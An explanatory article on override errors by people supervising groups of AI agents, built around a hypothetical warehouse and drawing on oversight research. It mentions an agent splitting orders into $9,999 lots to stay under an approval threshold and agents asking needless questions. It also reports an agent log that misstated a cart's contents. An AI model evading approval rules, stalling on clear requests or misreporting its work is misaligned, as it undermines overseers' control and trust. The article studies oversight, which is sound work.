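# Human override errors in systems of people and AI agents

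## What is an override error in a system of people and AI agents?

An override error is a mistake in how a person acts, or fails to act, on an automated system that makes its own decisions. For decades, pilots and plant operators have had to judge when to leave a machine alone and when to take over. Office and warehouse staff now have to make the same judgement, because companies have begun to run several AI agents side by side and expect employees to approve, correct or stop them.

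An agent is software, or a robot, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. There is no generally agreed definition, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's information and media technology regulator, but most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps. Many newer agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they exchange messages. A hybrid human-agent system is one in which people and agents both make decisions that change the outcome.

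### A warehouse with three agents

A hypothetical warehouse ships garden and household goods with the help of three AI agents. A stock agent reorders goods and chooses their shelves. A routing agent plans routes for the pickers, who collect the goods, and assigns each van a loading door. A staffing agent assigns forty workers to the aisles. The agents don't message each other, but they share a database, and any change one makes there alters what the other two do next. The evening manager arrives at 2 p.m. and the day manager leaves at 3 p.m., so for an hour both can give the agents instructions.

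On a hot day, the stock agent has moved the garden hoses, which are selling fast, to aisle 9 near the loading doors. The routing agent sends most pickers through aisle 9 because the walks are short, and trolleys begin to queue. Slow picking usually means there are too few pickers, so the staffing agent assigns six more people to the aisle, which makes the queue longer. This is a coordination failure, because each decision looks reasonable alone and the bad result came from how the agents' actions combined.

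Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In one of their hypothetical examples, a retailer's inventory agent orders large numbers of game consoles because demand is forecast to rise, while a pricing agent uses the same forecast to raise the price by 250%. Customers stop buying the consoles as the deliveries arrive.

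### Ways of stepping in

An intervention is a human act that changes what the agents do. The managers can approve a step that an agent has put on hold, such as a large order of hoses, answer an agent's question, correct a plan, take over a task, or stop everything. An override is an intervention that replaces an agent's decision with a person's, such as sending the six workers back. Answering a question isn't an override, because it doesn't replace a decision the agent has made.

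How often a manager does any of this depends on how the system is set up. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person reviews every action the agent proposes. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a fixed sum, and for failures. At the loosest, the agent works alone and a person may review the record afterwards.

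Interventions have drawbacks even when they are correct. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that the models in its laboratory study asked a needless question on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, such as asking which draft to send when only one fits. A manager with three such agents would spend much of the shift answering questions whose answers were already in the system. Corrections can also disrupt an agent's work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) treats changes of instruction midway through a task as a normal part of work with web agents, and it cites earlier experiments by Wu and colleagues in which reasoning models did much worse after users interrupted them or altered the problem.

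### When an intervention is an error

An override error is an intervention, or a failure to intervene, that was worse than an available alternative, given what the person could have known at the time. The term can apply even when the person overrides nothing, such as when a manager approves a bad plan or watches a queue grow without intervening.

At five past two the day manager has three options. She can wait until a quarter past, when the routing agent recalculates its routes; in seven out of ten earlier queues like this one, the recalculation cleared the aisle. She can send the six workers back. Or she can stop all three agents and run the floor by hand. Now add a variant in which one loading door has jammed, a notice on her second screen reports it, and the queue clears by itself only two times in ten. With invented costs, the choice looks like this:

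| Option | Late orders if the queue would clear by itself | Late orders if it would not | Average on an ordinary day | Average with a jammed door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 60 | 25 | 50 |
| Send the six workers back | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stop all agents | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

On an ordinary day waiting is best, and a manager who stops everything commits an error by wrong action. When the door is jammed, waiting is an error by failure to act. Let I stand for the information that she had or could have got in time, and L for the loss. Choosing option a is an error if some other available option b has a lower expected loss, E[L(b) | I] < E[L(a) | I]. Overlooking the notice doesn't excuse her, because she could have read it at a glance, but not knowing about the jam would excuse her if finding it meant a twenty-minute walk.

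A bad outcome alone is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Waiting leads to sixty late orders on three ordinary days in ten, but it is still the better bet. Luck can also hide a mistake. A biology laboratory asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies, but the agent used the speed of a single fly. That fly happened to walk at about the average pace, so the answer passed the test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and someone who checked only the number would have approved a bad method.

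Real managers have no such table, and the hardest entry to fill in is the chance that the agents will recover without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, estimated this chance for single agents. They collected 1,259 recordings of agents at work and marked 1,403 errors in them. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without outside help. The recovery rate was 54.8% in desktop-computer tasks and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two or three steps, and the slowest took 78.

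Whether such rates justify waiting depends on the costs. In the warehouse, waiting is the better choice only if the queue clears by itself more than 60% of the time. On the desktop tasks, agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of their errors, and agents on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. If the costs were the same as in the warehouse, a manager should step in with the older model and wait with the newer one. Stepping in can therefore become an error after a software update, even if it was the right choice before.

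Duan and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would recover from a given error, using only the task and at most the last five steps. Their best method was right about three times in four. A careful person with the same information would presumably also make some choices that turned out badly, and those would not be override errors. A serious limit of the recordings is that nobody intervened in them, so they show how often waiting would have worked but not whether stepping in would have worked better. Recovering from one error also doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish the task. Agents that recovered from only some of their errors finished 18.0% of their tasks, compared with 60.0% for those that recovered from all of them.

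The definition also shows why a simple count of overrides is misleading. IMDA advises companies to monitor how often staff override agents and how fast they respond, to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. A low override rate is a reason to look closer, but it can occur either because the agents are good or because staff are inattentive.

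### What goes wrong at the shift change

By 2:20, both managers are on the floor. The day manager wants the vans to leave on time and tells the staffing agent to keep aisle 9 full. The evening manager wants to protect the overtime budget and tells the same agent to send people home early. Each instruction is defensible, but they conflict, which makes them inconsistent interventions. The managers cannot rely on the agent to resolve the conflict. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models fail to keep stable priorities when their users' aims conflict, although it tested them with simulated users and synthetic scenarios.

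The staffing agent then recommends moving four people to the loading doors, with 92% confidence. The figure refers to loading speed, but the evening manager misreads it as the chance that the vans will leave on time, and approves the recommendation.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related mistake in a study of twelve employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate instead. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

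People also err in the other direction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, overrode accurate output.

At closing time, sixty orders are late and head office asks who is responsible. The record shows that the staffing agent moved people, the day manager moved some of them back, and the evening manager approved a plan that undid part of that, so it is unclear who is accountable. The nearest human may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The managers' own sense of their part may also be unreliable. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those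 who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, says that supervising agents requires adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. In the warehouse, any one of these can be missing on its own, and the resulting errors differ depending on which one it is.

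Knowledge gives a manager a realistic mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do next. Suppose the day manager believes that the staffing agent moves people only once an hour. She sends the six workers back and turns to something else. Four minutes later the agent, which still detects slow picking, returns them to aisle 9. Her action was wrong because she based it on a wrong prediction.

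A manager who understands the agents perfectly can still miss the moment to override them if her screen shows aisle 9 as fully staffed and nothing about the door. People who can't observe a problem usually err by failing to act. Showing her everything would hardly help, because a full log can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a quiz question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. A log can also be false. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues read, and believed, that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart when it held only two.

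A manager who lacks adequate controls does not commit an override error when she picks the best option available. If she wants to hold back one agent but her only buttons are "approve" and "stop all", both options are poor, and the fault lies with whoever designed the buttons. She does commit an override error if she relies on a control that only seems to work. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options and give a malfunctioning stop button as an example. Reid and colleagues imagine a subtler case, in which a new rule sends every order above $10,000 to the chief financial officer for approval, and the inventory agent responds by splitting its orders into lots of $9,999. An officer who trusts that rule will fail to act on orders that are never sent for approval.

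A sound decision can become an error if it takes effect too late. The evening manager decides at 2:10 to send the six workers back, but the instruction takes effect at 2:16, just after the routing agent has moved some pickers out of aisle 9 on its own. Together, the two changes leave the aisle short of people. Duan and colleagues recorded quick recoveries, which suggests that real interventions could often arrive after the problem has passed.

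Timely intervention is a slightly odd item in the list, because the other conditions are there to make it possible. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. Sterz and colleagues instead divide the conditions into causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two concern the person. A manager at the end of a long, dull shift may have all the necessary information and controls but no attention left, and one whose bonus depends on overtime may see the problem and prefer to leave it alone. The Data & Society list has no obvious place for self-control or intentions, but it does separate knowing how agents work from seeing what they are doing now. That distinction is useful because training can teach people how agents work, but only a better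 display can show them what the agents are doing.

Sterz and colleagues base their list on reasoning from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, not on experiments. Passi and Singh's list is not an experimental result either. Their cases come from one computational biology laboratory, whose researchers mostly examined the agents' work after it was finished.

### Where the evidence comes from

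Few studies examine people who intervene in groups of AI agents. Reid and colleagues studied only how agents affect one another and left hybrid systems, which include both people and agents, to future work. Most conclusions about override errors in hybrid systems therefore rely on related cases, some of which apply better than others.

| Evidence | What carries over to groups of AI agents | What does not |
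|---|---|---|
| People who supervise one AI agent, as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | How people read plans, logs and results from the same kind of software | How other agents react to a correction; with twelve people in a study, the sizes are rough |
| Recordings of agents and simulated users, as in Duan and colleagues and *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* | How often agents recover, and how they handle conflicting instructions | What real staff would have done, and with what effect |
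| Robot swarms with a human operator | How the timing of a command matters when many units affect one another | Swarm robots usually follow simple fixed rules; a language-model agent may respond differently to the same input |
| A single algorithm that advises a person | How often people override rightly and wrongly, where researchers know the correct answer | Chains of reactions among agents after the override |
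| Older automation, such as aircraft and industrial plants | How attention and skill hold up over long periods, with real accidents to learn from | The behaviour of software that revises its own plan as it works |

Findings about attention and reading generalize best, because the people are much the same in every row. The effect of a correction depends on how the particular agents respond to it, so findings about that effect generalize least.

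## Why do operators misjudge how a group of agents will behave?

An operator deciding whether to wait or step in needs to predict what the agents will do in either case. She bases that prediction on her mental model, but even accurate descriptions of each agent do not give her a mental model of the group.

### What the mental model has to contain

For each agent, the operator needs to know its goal, the data it receives, how long it takes to act, how it depends on the other agents, and how it reacts when a person gives it a command. For the warehouse, that knowledge might look like this:

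| | Stock agent | Routing agent | Staffing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fast-selling goods near the doors | Short walks for pickers | Enough pickers in each aisle |
| Data it receives | Sales and shelf space | Shelf positions and queues | Picking speed, but not the reason for it |
| Delay | Acts once an hour | Recalculates every fifteen minutes | Acts within a few minutes |
| Depends on | How fast the other two get goods out | Where the stock agent puts things | Both of the others, through picking speed |
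| Reaction to a command | Carries it out and keeps to it | Follows it until the next recalculation | Follows it, then moves people back if picking is still slow |

A manager could learn this whole table and still mispredict how the agents will behave together. Suppose she tells the stock agent to move the garden hoses from aisle 9 to aisle 4 to end the queue. At a quarter past two, the routing agent recalculates, finds the hoses in aisle 4 and sends most of the pickers there. Trolleys begin to queue, the staffing agent adds people as before, and by half past two aisle 4 looks the way aisle 9 did. Every agent has behaved as the table describes. To foresee the result, she would have had to work out in her head how each agent's output would affect the next, while doing the rest of her job. That work grows faster than the number of agents, since there are six possible one-way effects between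 pairs of agents in a group of three and ninety in a group of ten.

A rule that works for one agent can fail for a group, and a test of one agent would not reveal the problem. In a simple example, several agents each hold a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After every round, each agent learns how far the total is above or below the target and corrects its own number by that whole error. An agent playing alone reaches the target in one step. If three agents start with a total that is 10 too low, each adds 10 and the total becomes 20 too high. Each then subtracts 20, and the total becomes 40 too low. With n agents, an error e becomes (1 − n)e after each round, so the total swings back and forth forever with two agents and gets further from the target every round with three or more.

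Research on human crews distinguishes a task model, which covers procedures and equipment, from a team model, which covers the members' roles, tendencies and ways of communicating. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) describes team models as less stable than task models because they change with the situation and the people involved. The instability is probably worse with AI agents. Reid and colleagues point out that agents keep adapting to each other's changing behaviour, so a stable pattern of interaction can suddenly break down. An operator who once understood the group correctly may therefore misjudge it later.

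### What operators lose by only watching

People usually learn how a system behaves by running it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes this experience away from the operators who will later need it. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

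Both tasks require knowledge that operators do not get from watching. They can invent a strategy for an unusual situation only if they know how the process behaves, and they acquire and keep that knowledge by using it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller does not have that time and must act on very little information.

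Monitoring is also harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called it an "impossible task" to monitor a computer that makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how far to trust that judgement.

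Her remark about hidden faults applies especially well to groups of agents. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing failure, so that no trend is visible until the failure is beyond control. In the warehouse, if a loading door jams, an agent with no data about the jam might keep the number of finished orders steady for twenty minutes by assigning extra pickers. The manager would see normal output and conclude that the agents were coping, when one of them was using up the spare staff.

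*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Some of it is anecdote, such as the plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Parts of it concern the fine timing of manual control, which matters little to someone who types instructions to software. Its points about operators' knowledge and their understanding of the system's current state apply much better.

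Experimental support for them came twelve years later. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. Their result concerns decision time with one program, so it does not show how well people predict the behavior of several agents that react to each other.

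Giving operators some of the work back might help if passive monitoring is the cause, but later research has neither solved the problem nor settled whether this remedy works. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined such intermediate arrangements in a dynamic control task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later study, judged that only a few experiments had tested the idea systematically, with somewhat mixed results. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. If that holds for AI agents, better agents will make it harder for operators to intervene when they still need to.

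### Mode confusion

An operator who understands a system well can still predict it wrongly if she loses track of its mode, the setting that determines how it responds to a given input. Suppose the staffing agent has a planning mode and a live mode, and the evening manager types "six people to aisle 2" to see what would happen. The agent returns a forecast if it is in planning mode, but moves six people if it is in live mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats this kind of mistake as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

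Most of the early evidence came from airline cockpits. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied pilots' operational experience with the flight management system, the computer that automates much of an airliner's navigation, and tested experimentally how well pilots understood it. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they concluded more broadly that flexible systems demand more of their operators, because each additional mode is something else to learn about and keep track of. When designers add modes without helping operators meet these demands, operators make new kinds of errors.

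Each added agent multiplies the combinations of settings a manager may have to keep track of. If each of the three warehouse agents can run at any of IMDA's four levels of human involvement, the group has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations. Most of the differences won't matter on a given evening, but the manager has to know which ones do. For example, a silent agent is waiting for the manager if it runs at the strictest level, but has already acted if it runs at the loosest.

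Language-model agents complicate the concept further because, unlike airliners, they have no fixed list of modes. Reid and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a request can dramatically alter an agent's performance, and that agents may lose earlier instructions as an interaction grows longer. These are in effect changes of mode, but no indicator shows them. Perhaps for this reason, research on AI advisers focuses less on modes than on errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) concentrates on the error boundary, meaning whether a person knows when the AI is wrong. This is hard to learn even for one AI, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of error affect people's understanding.

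### An experiment with one person and two agents

Narayanan and Feigh tested directly whether it helps to know how two agents relate to each other. They recruited 80 participants online to play the manager of a disaster-relief team in a city after a storm. In each of twelve tasks, a participant had to place food and a generator on a map of 64 squares. One AI agent suggested a place for the food and another a place for the generator. Both agents also had to account for flooding and no-go areas, and each summarized this shared information in a map for the participant. The participant could accept or override either suggestion, and received a score for the two placements after each task.

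The experiment had four groups of twenty people. In two groups, the agents processed the shared information in the same way and produced identical summary maps. In the other two, the agents were incompatible, and their maps of the same flooding and no-go areas could contradict each other. One group in each pair received an explanation of how the agents' maps related. All the agents had a success rate of 50%, so nobody could do well by always trusting one of them.

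| Effect of the explanation on | When the agents were compatible | When the agents were incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Score | No detectable difference (p = 0.84) | Lower on average (p < 0.01) |
| Number of times people opened the data | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p < 0.01) |
| Time per decision | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Agreement with the agents | More (p < 0.001) | More (p < 0.05) |

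The lower score is surprising because, when the agents contradicted each other, people who had an accurate explanation made worse decisions on average than people who had none. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation produced an "illusion of understanding" at the start, while people without one noticed an inconsistency and checked more carefully. How much data people opened and how long they took to decide fit this account, but the experiment did not measure the illusion itself.

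They also argue that the explanation helps more with practice. Scores rose by about 1.03 points per task among people who had the explanation, which was statistically significant, and by 0.57 among those who didn't, which was not. But the difference between these slopes is 0.46, and if the reported margin of 0.4 on each slope is a standard error, the standard error of the difference is about 0.57. Twelve tasks are therefore too few to show that one group was learning faster.

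The findings on trust call for similar caution. People with the explanation accepted more of the agents' suggestions. Narayanan and Feigh interpret this as healthy, because the share of appropriate choices (accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones) did not differ between the groups. But if people accept more suggestions and that share stays the same, about half of the additional acceptances must be wrong. The explanation made people quicker and, with incompatible agents, lowered the effort and mental demand they reported, but it did not make them better at telling when an agent was wrong.

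The explanation did seem to prevent one misjudgement. When the agents were incompatible, participants who lacked the explanation thought the food agent made trouble for them more often, although both agents were equally competent. A manager who blames one agent for a conflict between two will probably correct the wrong one.

Two features of the experiment limit what a warehouse manager can learn from it. When the agents conflicted, extra checking could find the answer because a correct map was available, whereas in a warehouse there may be no correct version to find. The agents also never reacted to being overruled, because each task started with a new map. The experiment therefore tested whether people understand how two agents relate, but not whether they can predict what the group will do next, which is the part of the mental model that matters most for an override.

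### Can people manage agents like staff?

Managers with no better model of how a group of agents behaves will probably rely on their experience of managing people. Reid and colleagues think some of that experience transfers. Clear roles, limited permissions, oversight and good communication protocols help in both cases, and companies can limit what an agent can do, as they do with employees, without trying to perfect how it reasons. They also warn that this experience is not enough to prepare today's managers to run teams of agents, because agents are not accountable for what they do, the useful moments to step in may be different, and a manager needs to know how the system is configured and how it can fail. They make this comparison briefly in a report on other matters and did not test it.

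Managers often infer one skill from another, since a person who is good at physics is usually decent at mathematics. Agents' abilities are more uneven, which makes such inferences less reliable. In one hypothetical example, an agent forecasts seasonal demand expertly but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A human colleague would probably question the number, but the purchasing, production and transport agents accept it and commit the company to millions in needless costs. Agreement among agents can also mislead operators. Five employees who independently approve a transaction provide some reassurance, but five agents built on the same language model can all miss the same fraud.

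Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared groups of language models with groups of people in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. They used the guessing game described above, in which players who cannot communicate try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target within fifteen rounds. Groups had between two and seventeen players. In some games the players learned the exact size of the error, and in others they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The researchers matched the model groups to human groups from an experiment that Roberts and Goldstone published in 2011.

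Given the same feedback, people corrected on average about 77% of the error in a round and so moved gradually towards the target, while the models corrected about 139% and overshot it. An overshoot of that size would still shrink the error from round to round, so the average cannot explain why many groups of models never reached the target. Constant switching probably explains much of the failure. As human groups approached the target, more and more players left their numbers unchanged, which in effect made the group smaller and the problem easier. In the large human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game. No model in any condition did so, and many changed their number in every round.

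More information did not help the models as it helped people. In groups of two or three, people needed 9.3 rounds when they knew only the direction of the error and 4.3 when they also knew its size. With the same added information, groups of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, went from 7.2 rounds to 10.3. People also improved with practice, by half a round to one round per game, while most groups of models hardly improved. A manager who expected the models to improve with precise feedback and practice, as people do, would have misjudged them.

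Groups of models did not always do worse than groups of people. When small groups were told only the direction of their error, Llama needed fewer rounds than people. DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning slightly beat people in groups of four to seven, even when both were told the size of the error (8.1 rounds against 8.7). The models are also older than those companies now deploy, and the game forbids messages, which agents at work can often exchange. The game had no manager, so it shows that expectations based on people can be wrong, but not how often managers hold them.

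Even an accurate expectation may become wrong after a model is updated. Maini and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often, and the chance that it did so in a given round rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups of partly trained versions, which sometimes changed their numbers and sometimes kept them, often solved more games than groups that almost always did one or the other. A supplier could make a similar change in a routine update, and a manager used to agents that often change their answers might then assume that agents keeping theirs had stopped working.

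## How can a corrective action make a coordination failure worse?

A manager can identify a coordination failure correctly, choose a sensible correction and still leave the group worse off. She may correct again before the first correction has had time to work, give a command at a bad moment, or fix one quantity by using up another's safety margin. The evidence comes from a management game, the mathematics of robot swarms and an electricity grid, and none of it involves people correcting groups of AI agents. The mechanisms probably apply to those groups too, because they depend more on delays and on how parts affect one another than on what the parts are, but the effects may differ in size.

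### Acting again before the first correction has worked

Suppose the warehouse is 40 garden hoses short of its target and an order takes three periods to arrive. In period 1 the stock agent orders 40 hoses, exactly enough to close the gap, on top of the regular orders that replace what customers buy. In period 2 the manager sees that stock is still 40 short, concludes that the agent has done too little, and orders 40 more. In period 3 she does the same.

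| Period | Stock compared with target | New order | Units on order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | 40 (agent) | 40 |
| 2 | −40 | 40 (manager) | 80 |
| 3 | −40 | 40 (manager) | 120 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 80 |
| 5 | +40 | none | 40 |
| 6 | +80 | none | 0 |

The manager treated the unchanged stock level as evidence that the agent's order had failed. But stock would have been 40 short in period 2 whether the order was on its way or lost, so she couldn't tell from the stock level which had happened. An order confirmation or the stock level in period 4 would have let her tell. She should have ordered the shortfall minus whatever was already on order, which in period 2 comes to 40 − 40 = 0.

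People rarely follow that rule, as John Sterman of MIT found in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), an experiment using a board game called the Beer Game. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how many cases to order from the supplier above. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to pass along the chain, and the players may not talk to each other. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and nothing else disturbs the system.

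That single increase in customer demand caused large swings in orders and stock along the supply chain. Sterman analysed eleven games with 44 players. Customer demand never rose above eight cases, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32. The teams first ran short and then built up large surpluses, and their costs averaged about ten times those of a benchmark ordering rule. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers, wrongly believing that demand had gone up and down.

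Sterman then fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βL)

Here S′ is the stock the player wants, S is the actual stock and L is the amount already on order. Each week the player tries to close a fraction α of the gap and takes into account a fraction β of the outstanding orders, where β is 0 for someone who forgets them and 1 for someone who counts them fully. The average β was 0.34. Even if the warehouse manager gave outstanding orders that much weight, closing the whole gap she perceived would lead her to order 26.4 hoses in period 2 and 17.4 in period 3, and stock would end almost 44 above target.

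Sterman's game had no AI agents. With an agent in the chain, two decision-makers respond to the same gap, and each may fail to count what the other has ordered. The problem may also continue past period 6. An agent that ignores outstanding orders would cut its regular orders for as long as it detected a surplus. Those cuts would also take three periods to affect stock, so the warehouse would run short again after the surplus was gone. A manager who watched only the stock level would probably make the same mistake as Sterman's players and look for a cause outside her own orders.

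### Giving a command at the wrong moment

Even a correction given only once can go wrong. A group of agents still carrying out one command may be poorly placed to begin the next, and a short wait may improve its position.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) named this property in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. Each robot in a swarm follows local rules, reacting to what is near it, and the operator directs the whole swarm without steering every robot. A swarm shows neglect benevolence if it can perform better when the operator waits for some time between one command and the next. Let J(t) be the total cost of reaching the new goal, such as the time taken, when the operator waits for a time t before giving the new command. There is neglect benevolence if J(t) < J(0) for some t > 0, and the best time to give the command is the t that minimizes J(t).

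Nagavalli and colleagues proved that the property exists for a class of linear dynamical systems. In a linear system, the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the command (dx/dt = Ax + Bu). They also gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment and applied it to an operator changing a swarm's configuration.

A system described by a single number x shows how waiting can help. It starts at 0 and moves towards 10 at rate 1, so dx/dt = 10 − x. While x is still 0, the operator decides she wants it at 5, but the new command works at a rate of only 0.1, so after the switch dx/dt = 0.1(5 − x). If she switches at once, the distance to the goal after a time t is 5e^(−0.1t), which takes ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 time units, to shrink to 0.5. If she leaves the old command running, x = 10(1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 5 at t = ln 2, or about 0.7. If she switches at that moment,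 x stays at 5.

| Wait before redirecting | x at that moment | Total time until x is within 0.5 of 5 under the new command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| 3.0 | 9.5 | 25.0 |

Any wait of up to about 2.3 time units gives a shorter total than acting at once, so an operator who knew only to wait a little would usually gain something. Most of the gain depends on precise timing, though, since acting 0.3 units too late adds ten units to the total. Waiting also helps only because the old command happens to move x towards the new goal. If the new goal were −5, x would move away from it during the wait, and waiting 0.7 units would raise the total from 23 units to about 31.

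This calculation requires the system's equation, and nobody has one for a group of language-model agents. A manager may still know something that serves the same purpose, such as when the routing agent recalculates. It does so every quarter hour, which ends any command she has given it, so a command given at 2:14 would last one minute and one given at 2:16 would last fourteen. She can find the better moment without any mathematics if someone has told her the schedule.

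Nagavalli and colleagues argue that people have a limited ability to estimate the best moment to intervene, and that automated aids could calculate it for them. Their proof covers only the swarm, so it leaves open whether people can learn the timing with practice or would need a display that predicts the swarm's course.

### Repairing one quantity at the expense of another

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. In the half-hour before, grid operators had successfully corrected a different problem, but their correction had raised the voltage. The collapse was Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

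A power grid has some of the same structure as a group of AI agents. Each power plant has automatic controllers and protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a measured value crosses a limit. These devices exchange few messages, but each affects the voltage that the others measure. The human operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, can switch lines and equipment but can't direct every controller.

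The operators corrected two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the network. The episodes began at 12:03 and 12:19. Damping, given as a percentage, measures how quickly an oscillation dies away. When damping is near zero the oscillation continues, and when it is below zero the oscillation grows. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that damping rose from near zero to about 6% at the end of the first episode and to about 4% at the end of the second. The operators took several measures at once, so these figures don't show how much each one contributed.

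Most of the measures affected voltage through reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but sustains voltage. Voltage rises when equipment produces more reactive power or absorbs less of it. The net amount a transmission line produces is roughly BV² − XI², where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. Reconnecting an idle line adds a BV² term, and reducing the current through a line shrinks XI², the amount the line absorbs.

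| What the operators did | Why | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnected 11 lines inside Spain | To tie distant generators together more firmly | Upwards, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power |
| Reduced exports to France | To lighten the flow between the regions that were swinging | Usually upwards, because lines with less current absorb less |
| Changed the operating mode of the direct-current link to France | To help damp the swings | Upwards, as part of the same package |
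| Disconnected shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power | To correct low voltage during the swings | Upwards, until someone reconnected them |

In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its expert panel's final report, which confirms the trade-off. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) quotes its finding that the cut in exports and the new mode of the link worked against the oscillations but that "their nature led to an increase in voltage". For the reconnected lines, *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the report's explanation that connecting lines increases damping but also reactive power production and voltage. The reactors appear in the panel's briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

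The panel did not treat these actions as the main cause. Its simplified diagram of root causes shows lower line loading as one of several factors, without numerical shares. Others were ineffective voltage control at conventional power stations, renewable plants that did not respond to voltage, and a narrow gap between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which plants disconnect. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a UK Energy Research Centre commentary, quotes the report as calling ineffective voltage control in the Spanish system "the key phenomenon". ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters that there was no single cause, according to Euronews (2026).

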